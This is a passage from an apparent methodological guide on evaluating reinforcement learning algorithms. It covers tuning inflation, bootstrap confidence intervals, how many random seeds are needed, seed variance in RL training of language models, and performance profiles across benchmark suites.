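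Patterson and colleagues also used CHS to settle a dispute about exploration in DDPG, an algorithm for robot control. Some researchers explore by adding random noise that drifts smoothly over time to the algorithm's actions, and others add independent noise at each step. The search covered 36 configurations with three runs on each of 28 tasks (84 runs per configuration), and the winner was then tested with 30 new runs per task. Drifting noise did better on only ten of the 28 tasks, and there was no meaningful difference overall.

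### Scores at every tuning budget

Re-measurement gives the score for one search size, while *Show Your Work* plots a curve of expected best scores for that size and every smaller one. A 95th percentile over configurations corresponds to one point on this curve, at a search size of about 20 configurations. The full curve shows whether the algorithms rank differently at other search sizes and where further tuning stops helping.

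The horizontal axis can show time instead of configurations, which matters when one method takes longer to train. *Show Your Work* compared three ways of representing words in a text classifier, with 50 random configurations of each. With less than two hours for tuning, fixed word vectors (GloVe) were best. Between about six hours and a day, adding ELMo, a pretrained network that takes context into account, and leaving its weights unchanged worked better. With ten days, adjusting ELMo's weights gave the best results. An earlier study had recommended leaving the weights unchanged, which was best for only some of these tuning times.

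Readers can also use the curve in reverse to estimate how much tuning a published score required. *Show Your Work* estimated about 18 GPU days for one earlier paper, which had not reported the figure. For another, the estimate suggested that the baselines had received too little tuning.

These curves can mislead in reinforcement learning because they plot scores from the search. For the 20 equal configurations with three runs each, the expected best score rises from 50 for one configuration to 56.7 for five, 58.9 for ten and 60.8 for 20. On new runs the curve would be flat at 50, so the rise is not evidence that tuning improves performance.

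*Show Your Work* allows the seed to count as a hyperparameter, which suits users who keep the trained model but not those who retrain the algorithm. If each configuration has three runs, researchers can correct the curve without further training. They choose the winner at each budget using two of the runs, score it on the third, and average the scores over the three possible splits. The choices are slightly worse because they rest on only two runs, but the luck that helped a configuration win no longer raises its score.

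### JumpStart and its 162,864 policies

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) report the largest published set of tuning results for offline policy learning, where agents learn from a fixed dataset. They used nearly a million GPU hours to train 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. Half of the datasets were for Atari games and half for simulated robots and mazes. They ran five of the algorithms on all the datasets and the other five only on the robots and mazes. Most searches tried 200 configurations, with one run each. A run's score was its final policy's average over 100 episodes, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the average return in the dataset.

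Omi and colleagues first checked whether published settings allow a fair comparison of the algorithms. They trained several algorithms on 49 datasets with three seeds, using the original code and the recommended hyperparameters, or those for the most similar dataset. With these settings, BCQ, which restricts the agent to actions similar to those in the data, ranked above IQL, which avoids estimating the value of actions outside the data. After tuning, IQL overtook BCQ on both overall measures, the interquartile mean (IQM) and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below a score of 1.

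The tuned versions also used different code, so tuning may not explain the whole change. The reversal still shows that a ranking based on published settings can change after thorough tuning. Behavioural cloning also moved up, from near the bottom in earlier comparisons to around the middle on the robot and maze tasks. A variant that imitates only the more successful episodes came first on Atari. ACT, an imitation method that predicts several actions at a time, came first on the robot and maze tasks.

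A search of 200 configurations takes too much compute for most papers, so Omi and colleagues examined how quickly smaller searches approach the full result. On the robot and maze tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 configurations, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On Atari, the ranking was fairly stable after 10 to 25 configurations, while the best scores kept rising. Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 configurations as a practical compromise. Since these results follow the best single run, some of the late improvement may be luck.

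They also compared the effects of configurations and seeds for 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92 percent of the combinations, and in 83 percent after they removed outlying configurations. Extra seeds therefore can't make up for a search that missed the good settings. Among the top quarter of configurations, however, scores varied about as much between seeds as between configurations. This fits the two-stage approach of using the first part of the budget to try many configurations and the second to run the best one many times.

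Researchers can also select favorable datasets. When Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of the 57 robot and maze datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both measures in about 25 percent of subsets of ten datasets and in 15 percent of subsets of 20. They searched 8,000 such subsets and found some with 10 or 12 datasets in which ACT, BCQ or Decision Transformer clearly came first. Running new seeds doesn't prevent this kind of selection, so researchers should fix the list of tasks before they see any results.

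### What an average of the top quarter can show

In JumpStart's main tables, each algorithm's score on a dataset is the average of its top 25 percent of configurations. This rule is based on the finding that good configurations differ from each other about as much as repeated runs do. Omi and colleagues treat the average as a robust estimate of near-optimal performance, and computing it requires no further training.

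They tested the rule against new runs on the robot and maze tasks. For each algorithm and dataset pair in the test, they trained the configuration at the 95th percentile of the search with five seeds. The overall scores were nearly identical to those from the top-quarter averages, and the rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall correlation of 0.94 for the IQM and 0.83 for the optimality gap, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The tables are a reasonable basis for comparing algorithms across the whole set of robot and maze tasks, but the published check doesn't cover Atari.

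The close agreement doesn't mean that the top-quarter average is free of inflation. Suppose the configurations' true means follow a normal distribution around 50 with a standard deviation of 18, and seeds add a standard deviation of 10. The top quarter of scores then has a standard deviation of about 10, matching what Omi and colleagues observed. These figures follow for a large search with one run per configuration:

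| Quantity | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average of the top quarter, from the search | 76 |
| The same configurations on new runs | 70 |
| The configuration at the 95th percentile, on new runs | 76 |

In this example, luck raises the top-quarter average by six points, but the average also includes many configurations weaker than the one at the 95th percentile. The two effects cancel almost exactly here, but they may not on other datasets. For example, if all configurations were equally good, the top-quarter average would be 63 and the new runs would average 50.

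The average doesn't estimate the best score that tuning can achieve, either. In the same example, a user who tried about 13 configurations once each and retrained the best one could expect a score of 76, or about 85 after trying 50. Unlike a maximum, the average doesn't keep rising as the number of configurations grows, which matters because some of JumpStart's searches stopped well short of 200. But the search method concentrates on promising regions, so the top quarter depends on both the algorithm and how well the search worked.

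In the tables, the margin of error for a single dataset describes an average over configurations that were picked for scoring well. It doesn't measure how far the group's average would fall on new runs. If 200 configurations were equally good, with a true mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the entry would be about 63 ± 1.4. On the Atari game Private Eye, BCQ has the highest score, 5.669 ± 3.896, while three of the other four algorithms score 1.000. BCQ is by far the weakest algorithm on Atari overall, so a few extreme runs probably explain this result.

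The tables also leave out the other three quarters of the configurations, so an algorithm that usually fails can look as good as one that usually works. In a separate experiment across 25 environments, six algorithms had an overall IQM of 0.47 without tuning, using their software library's default settings, and 0.93 by the top-quarter rule. Omi and colleagues then built new defaults using only configurations from other environments, taking the median of each numerical hyperparameter among the top 10 percent. The new defaults scored 0.70 in the 25 environments, achieving about half of the improvement from full tuning.

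Omi and colleagues released the score and hyperparameters of every policy. Readers can use those files to calculate the median configuration, the share of failures or a budget curve for one dataset.

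## Attaching an interval to the result, and choosing the number of runs

Using new runs removes selection inflation from a score, but their average still depends on the seeds. In the experiment by Henderson and colleagues, two groups of five TRPO runs differed only in their seeds, yet their results looked like those of two different algorithms. If the groups had been labeled as different algorithms, researchers could have presented the gap as progress. A confidence interval helps prevent this mistake by showing how much a result might change with other seeds.

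The low p-value from their t-test overstates the evidence for a real difference, because the test covered all of training, and neighbouring points on a learning curve come from the same five agents. Ten runs can also be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and even a perfectly calibrated test at the 5 percent level would produce a "significant" difference for about six of them.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) ran the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah with two sets of five seeds and presented the results as two different algorithms. The 95 percent intervals hardly overlapped, and both a t-test and a bootstrap interval found a significant difference. When they repeated such same-algorithm comparisons many times, the bootstrap wrongly found a difference in about 10 percent of those with five runs per set, twice the intended rate.

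### The stratified bootstrap, step by step

A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure meant to give an interval containing the true value in 95 percent of repeated experiments. The percentage of intervals that contain it in practice is the procedure's coverage. The interval describes uncertainty about a summary such as the mean, so it narrows with more runs, while the spread of scores across single runs does not.

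The textbook interval for a mean is the average plus or minus t × s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the N scores and t is a multiplier that grows as N shrinks. It assumes roughly normal scores. The bootstrap drops that assumption and treats the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs that could have happened. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified version for benchmarks with many tasks. For two algorithms with N runs on each of M tasks, it works like this:

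1. Normalise all scores.
2. For the first algorithm, draw N runs with replacement from its N runs on the first task. Some runs will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
3. Do the same on every other task, always drawing from that task's own runs.
4. Calculate the summary, such as the mean over tasks, from the resampled table.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second algorithm and subtract one summary from the other.
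6. Repeat everything 50,000 times and sort the differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the interval.

Resampling runs within each task keeps the mix of tasks fixed. Otherwise, a resample might contain many runs of an easy game and few of a hard one. The interval therefore applies to new seeds on the same tasks, not to other tasks.

When each task has only one or two runs, Agarwal and colleagues suggest resampling the tasks as well, to estimate how the result might change with a different set of games. On the full Atari benchmark, this gave much wider intervals because scores differ widely between easy and hard games.

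### One interval for the difference

In the invented scores from the start, algorithm A's mean is 6.7 points higher than B's. The 95 percent interval is 55.7 to 62.5 for A and 27.6 to 77.2 for B. Which algorithm is better depends on the difference between them, which neither interval measures.

Welch's method, a t-interval that allows the two algorithms to have different spreads, gives an interval for the difference directly. The standard error of the difference is √(4.7²/10 + 34.7²/10), or 11.1 points, and the multiplier is 2.25, so the interval is 6.7 ± 24.9, or about −18 to 32. The ten runs of each algorithm are compatible with a large lead for either one, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from B. A percentile bootstrap gives a narrower interval, about −13 to 28, but leads to the same conclusion.

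The interval for the difference between two scores can exclude zero even when their separate intervals overlap, so readers apply too strict a test when they treat overlap as no difference, as they often do. Suppose one algorithm scores 60 ± 4 and another 66 ± 4. The intervals overlap between 62 and 64, but independent errors partly cancel, so the interval for the difference is 6 ± 5.7, which excludes zero. For intervals of equal width, requiring no overlap means the gap must be 1.4 times as large, or that detecting the same gap takes about twice as many runs.

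An interval that includes zero isn't evidence that two algorithms perform equally, either. On the simulated robot Walker2d, Henderson and colleagues found that the algorithm ACKTR scored 44 percent higher than DDPG, with an interval from −81 to 112 percent. With so few runs, the experiment could have missed a doubling of the score.

Some recent papers pair the runs by giving both algorithms the same seeds and subtracting one algorithm's score from the other's for each seed. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does this with 50 seeds and resamples the seeds 50,000 times. Pairing narrows the interval if a seed that suits one algorithm also suits the other, for instance by producing an easy sequence of training maps. This is unlikely to help on Atari, where Agarwal and colleagues trained the same algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds and found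 little correlation between the two sets of scores. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) treats runs as unpaired when comparing statistical tests.

Pairing can widen the interval when there are few seeds. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares a new training method for a vision-language model with DAPO, an existing one, using three shared seeds. The gains were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, for a mean of 3.15 and a paired interval of 1.64 to 4.65. Welch's method on the same six scores gives 2.40 to 3.90. The scores of the two methods didn't rise and fall together, so pairing only lost some information about the spread. Both intervals exclude zero, but researchers should decide whether to pair before they see which interval is narrower.

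### The Atari 100k sampling study

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much a published median score depends on which runs a paper happens to have. They trained several algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k. Including some extra runs for checking the intervals, they trained 18,200 agents, which took 2,400 to 3,600 GPU days. They then drew a small set of runs from the 100, as if for a separate paper, and calculated the median human-normalised score over the games. They repeated this 100,000 times.

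The medians varied so much that some published figures were far above or below the algorithm's expected value. Published scores had put OTR ahead of DER, another variant of the Rainbow algorithm, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better. On this benchmark the median needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly assume are enough.

In another test, they compared SPR, an agent that also learns to predict its own future representations, with a copy whose scores they had multiplied by a fixed amount. Confirming a 25 percent improvement in the median took 25 runs per game, and confirming a 10 percent improvement took 100. When they left the scores unchanged, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20 percent. (The interquartile mean detected the same improvements with far fewer runs.)

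The sample median is biased as well as noisy, meaning that its errors don't average out to zero. Suppose an algorithm's true scores on three games are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, so the true median is 0.2. In an experiment, the third game almost always has the highest score, so the sample median is the higher of the other two games' noisy averages, in effect a best-of-two score. If each average has a standard deviation of 0.05, the sample median is about 0.03 too high on average.

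The bias can be downward when the games' scores are spaced differently, so it doesn't cancel when algorithms are compared. SPR's expected median was 0.03 higher with 5 runs than with 100, which is more than a third of its average improvement of 0.08 over a version of DrQ, another agent.

The study also shows the value of an interval for the difference. With five runs, the improvement of that version of DrQ over DER lay between 0.01 and 0.21. SPR's advantage over DER wasn't statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs confirmed it, so a paper that concluded from ten runs that SPR was no improvement would have been wrong.

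### Coverage with three, ten and thirty runs

Agarwal and colleagues tested the intervals with 200 runs of DER per game. They drew 10,000 small sets of runs, built a 95 percent interval from each, and counted how many intervals contained the value computed from all 200. For summaries over the whole suite, coverage was good from about ten runs per game. For the mean score on a single game, good coverage took at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games coverage was still below 95 percent at 30. With three runs, even the suite-wide intervals were too narrow.

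With one game and three runs, a 95 percent percentile bootstrap interval for the mean runs from the lowest score to the highest. This is because one resample in 27 draws the lowest score three times, another draws the highest three times, and 1/27 is more than 2.5 percent. If scores are symmetric around the mean, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the mean only 75 percent of the time. Coverage can be far lower for an algorithm that rarely succeeds. If 10 percent of runs succeed, 73 percent of three-run samples contain no success, and the interval then spans only the scores of failed runs.

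Having many games solves most of this problem, because 26 games with three runs each provide 78 scores. But the bootstrap still underestimates the variance, because resampled runs vary around the sample's own average, which is closer to them than the true mean is. With N runs per game, the bootstrap captures on average only (N − 1)/N of the variance. For three runs that is two thirds, which makes the interval about 18 percent too narrow however many games there are. A nominal 95 percent interval for the mean then contains the true mean only about 89 percent of the time. Using a nominal 98.4 percent interval instead roughly corrects this.

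*CRAX* used fast simulation to run every baseline with 20 seeds on eight tasks, which showed how the interval shrinks as seeds are added. The interval for the final score was about ±90 percent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 percent with three and ±22 percent with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to have similar scores. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is stable. On the hardest tasks, where agents sometimes fail completely, the interval was still about ±30 percent with 20 seeds.

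Patterson and colleagues show that t-intervals fail when scores have a long tail and that the percentile bootstrap fails with too few runs. In one of their examples, accurate bootstrap intervals required about 20 runs. Some other intervals are valid for any distribution with known bounds, but they are very wide. One such method needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference between DQN and another algorithm, while the percentile bootstrap needed 30.

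### Why a 95th percentile needs more runs than a mean

The figures so far are for means and medians. Estimating an upper percentile as precisely takes more runs, because few scores fall near it. With n runs, the standard error of the q-quantile is about √(q(1 − q)/n)/f, where f is the density of scores at that quantile. For normally distributed scores, the standard error of the 95th percentile is 2.1 times that of the mean, so matching the mean's precision takes about 4.5 times as many runs for the 95th percentile and about 14 times as many for the 99th.

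This approximation holds only for large samples. By the 1 − q^n rule, the true 95th percentile lies above every score in 60 percent of ten-run experiments. It takes 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance that at least one score exceeds that percentile. With fewer runs, an interval built from the ranks of the scores, with no assumption about their distribution, has no upper end.

With 100 runs, such an interval extends from the 90th lowest score to the 99th. If the scores are normal, it is about 0.9 standard deviations wide, compared with 0.4 for the mean. Percentiles over configurations are easier to estimate in a large random search because every configuration counts as a separate draw. The search by Andrychowicz and colleagues, for example, had about 333 configurations per loss function.

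The bootstrap can't give a reliable interval for a best-of-N score. A resample of n runs includes the highest one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 65 percent for ten runs and approaches 63 percent for large n. Nearly two thirds of the resamples therefore have the same maximum as the original runs, and none can have a higher one. For B's ten scores, the 95 percent bootstrap interval for the maximum is 70 to 95, but a second set of ten runs would have an even chance of beating 95. The bootstrap fails in the same way for an interpolated 95th percentile from ten runs, which is calculated from only the top two scores.

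An interval computed from selected runs is more misleading because it looks like an ordinary interval. For the top three runs of each algorithm, Welch's method gives B a lead of 26 points, with an interval of about 14 to 38. A reader would conclude that B is clearly better, though the interval from all twenty runs included zero and A had the higher mean.

Selection raised B's average and also cut the standard deviation of its scores from 34.7 to 5.1, because the selected runs have similar scores. The interval formula does not account for the seven discarded runs. A valid interval for typical performance must be computed from all the runs or from new ones.

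### Choosing the number of runs

A researcher can calculate the number of runs in advance from the smallest difference worth detecting. Colas and colleagues distinguish the error of claiming a difference that doesn't exist from the error of missing one that does. The usual 5 percent significance level limits the chance of the first error. A test's power is its chance of avoiding the second, and 80 percent is a common target. The table gives the interval width and the difference that a t-test detects with 80 percent power, both in standard deviations of a single run. It assumes normal scores with the same spread for both algorithms.

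| Runs of each algorithm | 95% interval for the difference | Difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | ±1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | ±0.94 | 1.3 |
| 20 | ±0.64 | 0.91 |
| 30 | ±0.52 | 0.74 |
| 100 | ±0.28 | 0.40 |

In a tutorial example by Colas and colleagues, two versions of DDPG differed by 1,382 points on HalfCheetah after five runs each, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. A real difference of that size had a 51 percent chance of going undetected with five runs and a 19 percent chance with ten. They therefore ran each version ten times, and the interval for the difference was 732 to 2,612.

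This method is weak because the standard deviation has to come from a small pilot study. An estimate from five runs can easily be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.7 times the true value. The calculated number of runs is proportional to the square of that estimate, so it may be as low as an eighth of the right number or nearly three times as high. It is safer to do more runs than the calculation gives.

For algorithms as uneven as A and B, detecting a true difference of 6.7 points with 80 percent power would take about 215 runs of each. Because A hardly varies, about 33 runs of A and 240 of B would give the same power with over a third less computation.

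Jordan and colleagues reach a similarly discouraging conclusion for whole benchmarks. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small classic tasks, which gave them a nearly exact ranking. They then drew 1,000 smaller experiments of each size, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per algorithm-task pair, and checked whether bootstrap intervals contained the true scores and separated the algorithms.

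The intervals became reliable between 10 and 100 seeds, depending on how the experiment weighted the tasks. At 100 seeds they were still about 0.15 wide on average, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds. Jordan and colleagues advise against relying on bootstrap intervals in general benchmarks with fewer than 100 seeds.

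Jordan and colleagues need more runs than the ten of Agarwal and colleagues because the two groups set different tests. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether one interval, for one algorithm's overall score, has the right coverage. Jordan and colleagues made three choices that each raise the number of runs needed: they required the intervals of all eight algorithms to be right at once, normalised each score by the performance of other algorithms, and counted two algorithms as separate only if their intervals didn't overlap.

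An accurate interval can still be too wide to rank the algorithms, and separating algorithms with similar scores takes many runs under any method. Ten runs per task can be enough to show that a new algorithm scores between 0.05 and 0.20 higher than another on a set of 26 games, but often aren't enough to show that it is the best of eight.

| Aim | Runs per task |
|---|---|
| Interval for an average over about 26 games | About 10 |
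| Interval for the mean on one game | At least 20 to 30 |
| Difference of one standard deviation on one task, 80% power | 17 |
| Median over the Atari 100k games | 50 to 100 |
| A 95% chance that one run exceeds the 95th percentile | 59 |
| The best of several similar algorithms | Hundreds to thousands |

If each of 26 games is tested separately at the 5 percent level, two identical algorithms will differ "significantly" on at least one game about 74 percent of the time. The simplest correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend, is to divide the level by the number of tests.

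### Seeds in reinforcement learning for language models

The same arithmetic applies when researchers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model's reasoning, but the spread between runs varies greatly between setups. *What Broke & Why* uses a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds. With that spread, detecting a 5-point gain with 80 percent power takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes almost 100.

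*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found much less variation in models that write code. Over three seeds, the standard deviation was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. With a standard deviation of 1 point, six seeds are enough to detect a 2-point gain. The number of seeds needed therefore varies between projects, and researchers should measure the spread in their own setup.

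It has to be the right spread. Several kinds of noise affect a score, and *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares agents with and without memory on small grid worlds, separates them. Leaving aside how hard the maps are in general, the variance of an average score is

σ²(seed)/n(s) + σ²(seed × map)/(n(s) × n(m)) + σ²(noise)/(n(s) × n(m) × n(r))

for n(s) training seeds, n(m) test maps and n(r) evaluations on each map. The middle term arises because some agents find particular maps easier than other agents do. More maps or evaluations shrink the second and third terms, but only more training runs shrink the first.

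Suppose training seeds add a standard deviation of 5 points and a single evaluation adds 8. The score from one run evaluated once then has a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Averaging 16 evaluations of the same run reduces it to 5.4, and more evaluations cannot reduce it below 5. Averaging 16 runs evaluated once each reduces it to 2.4.

Evaluation noise can be large too. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine finished models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points from the evaluation seed alone. One of the tests, AIME'24, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds more than three points. Those standard deviations don't include variation from retraining. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar for a limited number of test questions.

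Reducing the noise may take less computation than adding seeds. In a comparison described in *What Broke & Why*, storing the model's weights in a 4-bit format cut the standard deviation between seeds to about a third, and the number of seeds required from 56 to about 7.

### When one run is all anyone can afford

A single training run of a large model can take more computation than most laboratories have, so researchers often report results from one run. One run gives no estimate of the spread between runs, so any interval attached to its result must describe something else. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) trained each configuration once and states that its confidence intervals, calculated from individual test requests, don't describe variation across training runs.

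One successful run is weak evidence of how often a method works. A single success would be surprising from a method that works in fewer than 5 percent of runs, but it is compatible with any higher success rate. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* calculates that if all 50 seeds succeed, a new seed has at least a 92.9 percent chance of success. The same formula gives lower bounds of 72 percent for ten successes out of ten and 44 percent for three out of three.

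Comparing two methods with one run each requires an estimate of the standard deviation across seeds from other runs. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of one run, so it has to exceed about 2.8 single-run standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level. That is 14 points if the standard deviation across seeds is 5 points, and 2.8 points if it is 1 point.

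*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows how a smaller gap can mislead. It compares a new method, Cue-GRPO, with standard GRPO on competition mathematics. In the main experiment, with seed 42, Cue-GRPO solved 8.6 percent of problems at the first attempt and GRPO solved 7.6 percent. With the other two seeds, GRPO was ahead by 0.1 and 0.5 points. The average gain over the three seeds was 0.1 points, with a paired interval of about −1.8 to 2.1.

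The result for 256 attempts per problem held up better. Cue-GRPO led on all three seeds, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points, which gives an interval of about 0.8 to 6.0. The main experiment showed two improvements, and a reader couldn't have known from it alone that one of them would disappear.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to each run's pass rate as computation increased, and estimated the ceiling that the curve approaches. Three independent runs of their recipe, ScaleRL, gave an error margin of ±0.02 for this ceiling. They used that margin to judge variants of the recipe that they could train only once, at up to 16,000 GPU hours each.

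By this standard, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision made a clear difference in an earlier recipe, raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Most variants of ScaleRL reached similar ceilings, so Khatri and colleagues compared how fast the variants improved instead. The approach is sensible, but it assumes that every variant is as stable as the recipe they repeated. A margin from three runs is also very rough, since the estimated standard deviation can be anywhere from a sixth of the true value to almost twice it.

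Their largest run used 100,000 GPU hours, and they did it once. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run and predicted the second half, and the results followed the prediction closely. One run is enough to test that prediction because it provides both the data for the forecast and the outcome. However, one run doesn't establish that another seed would reach the same ceiling.

When researchers can't do repeated runs, Jordan and colleagues recommend choosing questions that need little extra computation. For example, a researcher can save a copy of an agent partway through training, train it briefly with one exploration method, record the change, then return to the saved copy and try another method. This compares the methods' short-term effects on one agent. For ordinary benchmark results from few runs, they advise presenting the scores as examples of possible outcomes and making any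 claim about the ranking more cautious.

Doing three runs instead of one makes large effects much easier to defend. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times with each of two methods and evaluated every final checkpoint, without choosing a seed or checkpoint by its test score. The baseline solved 47.9 percent of familiar tasks, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the new method scored 20.8 percentage points higher.

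On unfamiliar tasks the gain was 5.0 points, and again every run of the new method beat every run of the baseline. That alone is modest evidence, because two identical methods with three runs each would separate completely one time in ten. The size of the gap relative to the spread is more convincing. But all the runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so the spread doesn't include variation from the earlier stage of training.

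## Comparing algorithms over many tasks with performance profiles and robust averages

A confidence interval shows how uncertain a summary is, but the researcher still has to choose the summary. Of the invented algorithms A and B, A has the higher mean, but B has the higher 95th percentile. A performance profile makes such disagreements visible by plotting, for every score threshold, the share of all runs that score above it.

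### A profile drawn by hand

To draw the profile of ten runs, start at height 1 on the left, move right along the score axis, and step down by a tenth at each score. These are some of the heights for A, whose scores lie between 52 and 66, and B, whose scores lie between 5 and 95:

| Runs scoring above | 10 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
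| B | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

A's curve stays at the top until 52 and then falls steeply, while B's slopes down across nearly the whole range. One of B's runs scored exactly 70, so it doesn't count as above 70. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts scores equal to the threshold, which would raise B's share at 70 to 40 percent. The difference matters mainly when many runs have the same score, such as when failed runs all score zero.

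The usual summaries can all be read from the same curve. The median is the score at height 0.5. A's curve is flat at that height from 58 to 60 and B's from 55 to 62, so their medians are the midpoints, 59 and 58.5. The 95th percentile is the score at height 0.05. With ten runs, the curve drops from 0.1 to 0 at the best run, so the 95th percentile read this way is the maximum, 66 for A and 95 for B, as it is under the nearest-rank convention.

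If no score is negative, the mean is the area under the curve. Each run adds a strip one tenth high and as long as its score, so the ten strips add up to the average, 59.1 for A and 52.4 for B. To the left of 58, A's curve encloses 15.6 points more than B's, because few of A's runs score low. To the right of 60, B's curve encloses 8.9 points more, which leaves A with a lead of 6.7 points.

### From one task to a suite

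For a suite of M tasks with N runs each, Agarwal and colleagues define the profile as

F(τ) = (1/M) × the sum over tasks m of (number of runs on task m with a normalised score above τ) / N

The height of a performance profile at τ is the share of all M × N runs that score above τ. On Atari, the height at τ = 1 is the share of runs that beat the human reference score.

A single extreme run hardly affects the curve. With 26 games and five seeds there are 130 runs, so one run can change the curve's height by at most 0.8 percentage points at any threshold, though it could change the mean by any amount.

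Some papers average each task's runs first and plot the share of tasks whose average exceeds the threshold. Agarwal and colleagues advise against this because the resulting curve is biased and usually noisier. It also hides failures. For B alone, the curve would be a single step at 52.4, as if B always scored above 50, although four of its ten runs scored 40 or less.

Agarwal and colleagues also use the stratified bootstrap to draw a 95 percent band around each curve. The band applies to each threshold separately, so a curve can fall outside its band at some threshold more than 5 percent of the time.

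### Dominance and crossing curves

One algorithm stochastically dominates another if its curve is never lower and is higher somewhere. Its mean, median, percentiles and expected best of N runs, for every N, are then at least as high. If one curve is clearly above another, and both include every run and have narrow bands, readers don't need to worry that the paper chose a flattering summary.

One agent can dominate another over a pooled suite without winning on every task. Suppose one agent scores 1.0 on the first game and 3.0 on the second, and another scores 2.9 and 0.9. The first agent's curve is never below the second's, yet the first agent does far worse on the first game.

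On large suites, the curves usually cross, and the ranking depends on which scores matter to the reader. A and B cross between 58 and 60, so A is better for a user who needs at least 50 points and B is better for one who needs at least 70. In Agarwal and colleagues' results for the full Atari benchmark, IQN, a descendant of DQN, had a lower curve than Rainbow for thresholds below 2 and a higher one above. IQN is therefore more likely to reach twice the human score, but Rainbow seems better at matching it.

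### The upper tail belongs to a few games

The right-hand end of a pooled profile usually shows which games have high normalised scores, rather than what happens when an algorithm gets lucky. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025) lists the individual runs of several agents on the 26 games of Atari 100k, with five seeds per game. One agent, DIAMOND, learns a simulation of each game and trains inside it.

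The top 5 percent of DIAMOND's 130 runs is six or seven runs. The first six are all from Boxing or Krull, and the seventh is from Breakout. All ten runs of Boxing and Krull are in the top 12, so even the lowest-scoring run on these games beat every run on 22 other games. The human reference scores on these games are low, which makes the normalised scores high. Four earlier agents had average normalised scores of 6.35 on Boxing and 0.014 on Seaquest. A Seaquest run could score twenty times that average and still be far below the top 5 percent.

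DIAMOND's 95th percentile over all runs is about 6.9, but nobody can expect to reach that by retraining it twenty times on a game of their choice. To find out how much luck contributes, a researcher has to compare runs of the same game:

| Game | DIAMOND's five runs | Mean | Best run above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 8.28, 8.12, 6.99, 6.84, 5.94 | 7.23 | 14% |
| Krull | 7.25, 7.11, 7.06, 6.13, 5.29 | 6.57 | 10% |
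| Breakout | 6.91, 5.11, 4.25, 3.69, 2.75 | 4.54 | 52% |

Boxing and Krull fill the tail of the pooled profile, but seeds matter much more on Breakout. There are three practical ways to separate the two effects:

- List the runs in the top 5 percent by game. This takes a minute and shows whether two or three games supply most of them.
- Divide each score by the mean of its game's runs, then draw the profile of these ratios. Its upper tail contains runs that did unusually well for their game. The ratios are meaningless on games where the mean is close to zero or negative, so those need a separate plot.
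- Take the upper percentile over seeds within each game and average the results over games. This measures luck directly, but with five seeds the percentile is little more than each game's maximum.

### From solver times to run scores

Performance profiles come from research on optimisation software. According to *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017), similar plots existed earlier but became mainstream only after Dolan and Moré's *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002). That paper compared programs by how long they took to solve a set of problems. A few hard problems dominated the average time. Researchers also had to discard any problem that one of the programs failed to solve, which was unfair to the most reliable programs.

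Dolan and Moré divided each program's time on a problem by the fastest program's time on the same problem. A program's profile shows the share of problems on which this ratio is at most τ, so it rises from left to right. Its height at τ = 1 is the share of problems on which the program was fastest, and the height at which it levels off is the share the program solved.

They tested four programs on 44 problems and found that the programs' curves crossed, so which one looked best depended on the measure used. LOQO was the fastest on about 61 percent of the problems, MINOS was the best choice for solving three quarters of them efficiently, and SNOPT solved the most, over 90 percent.

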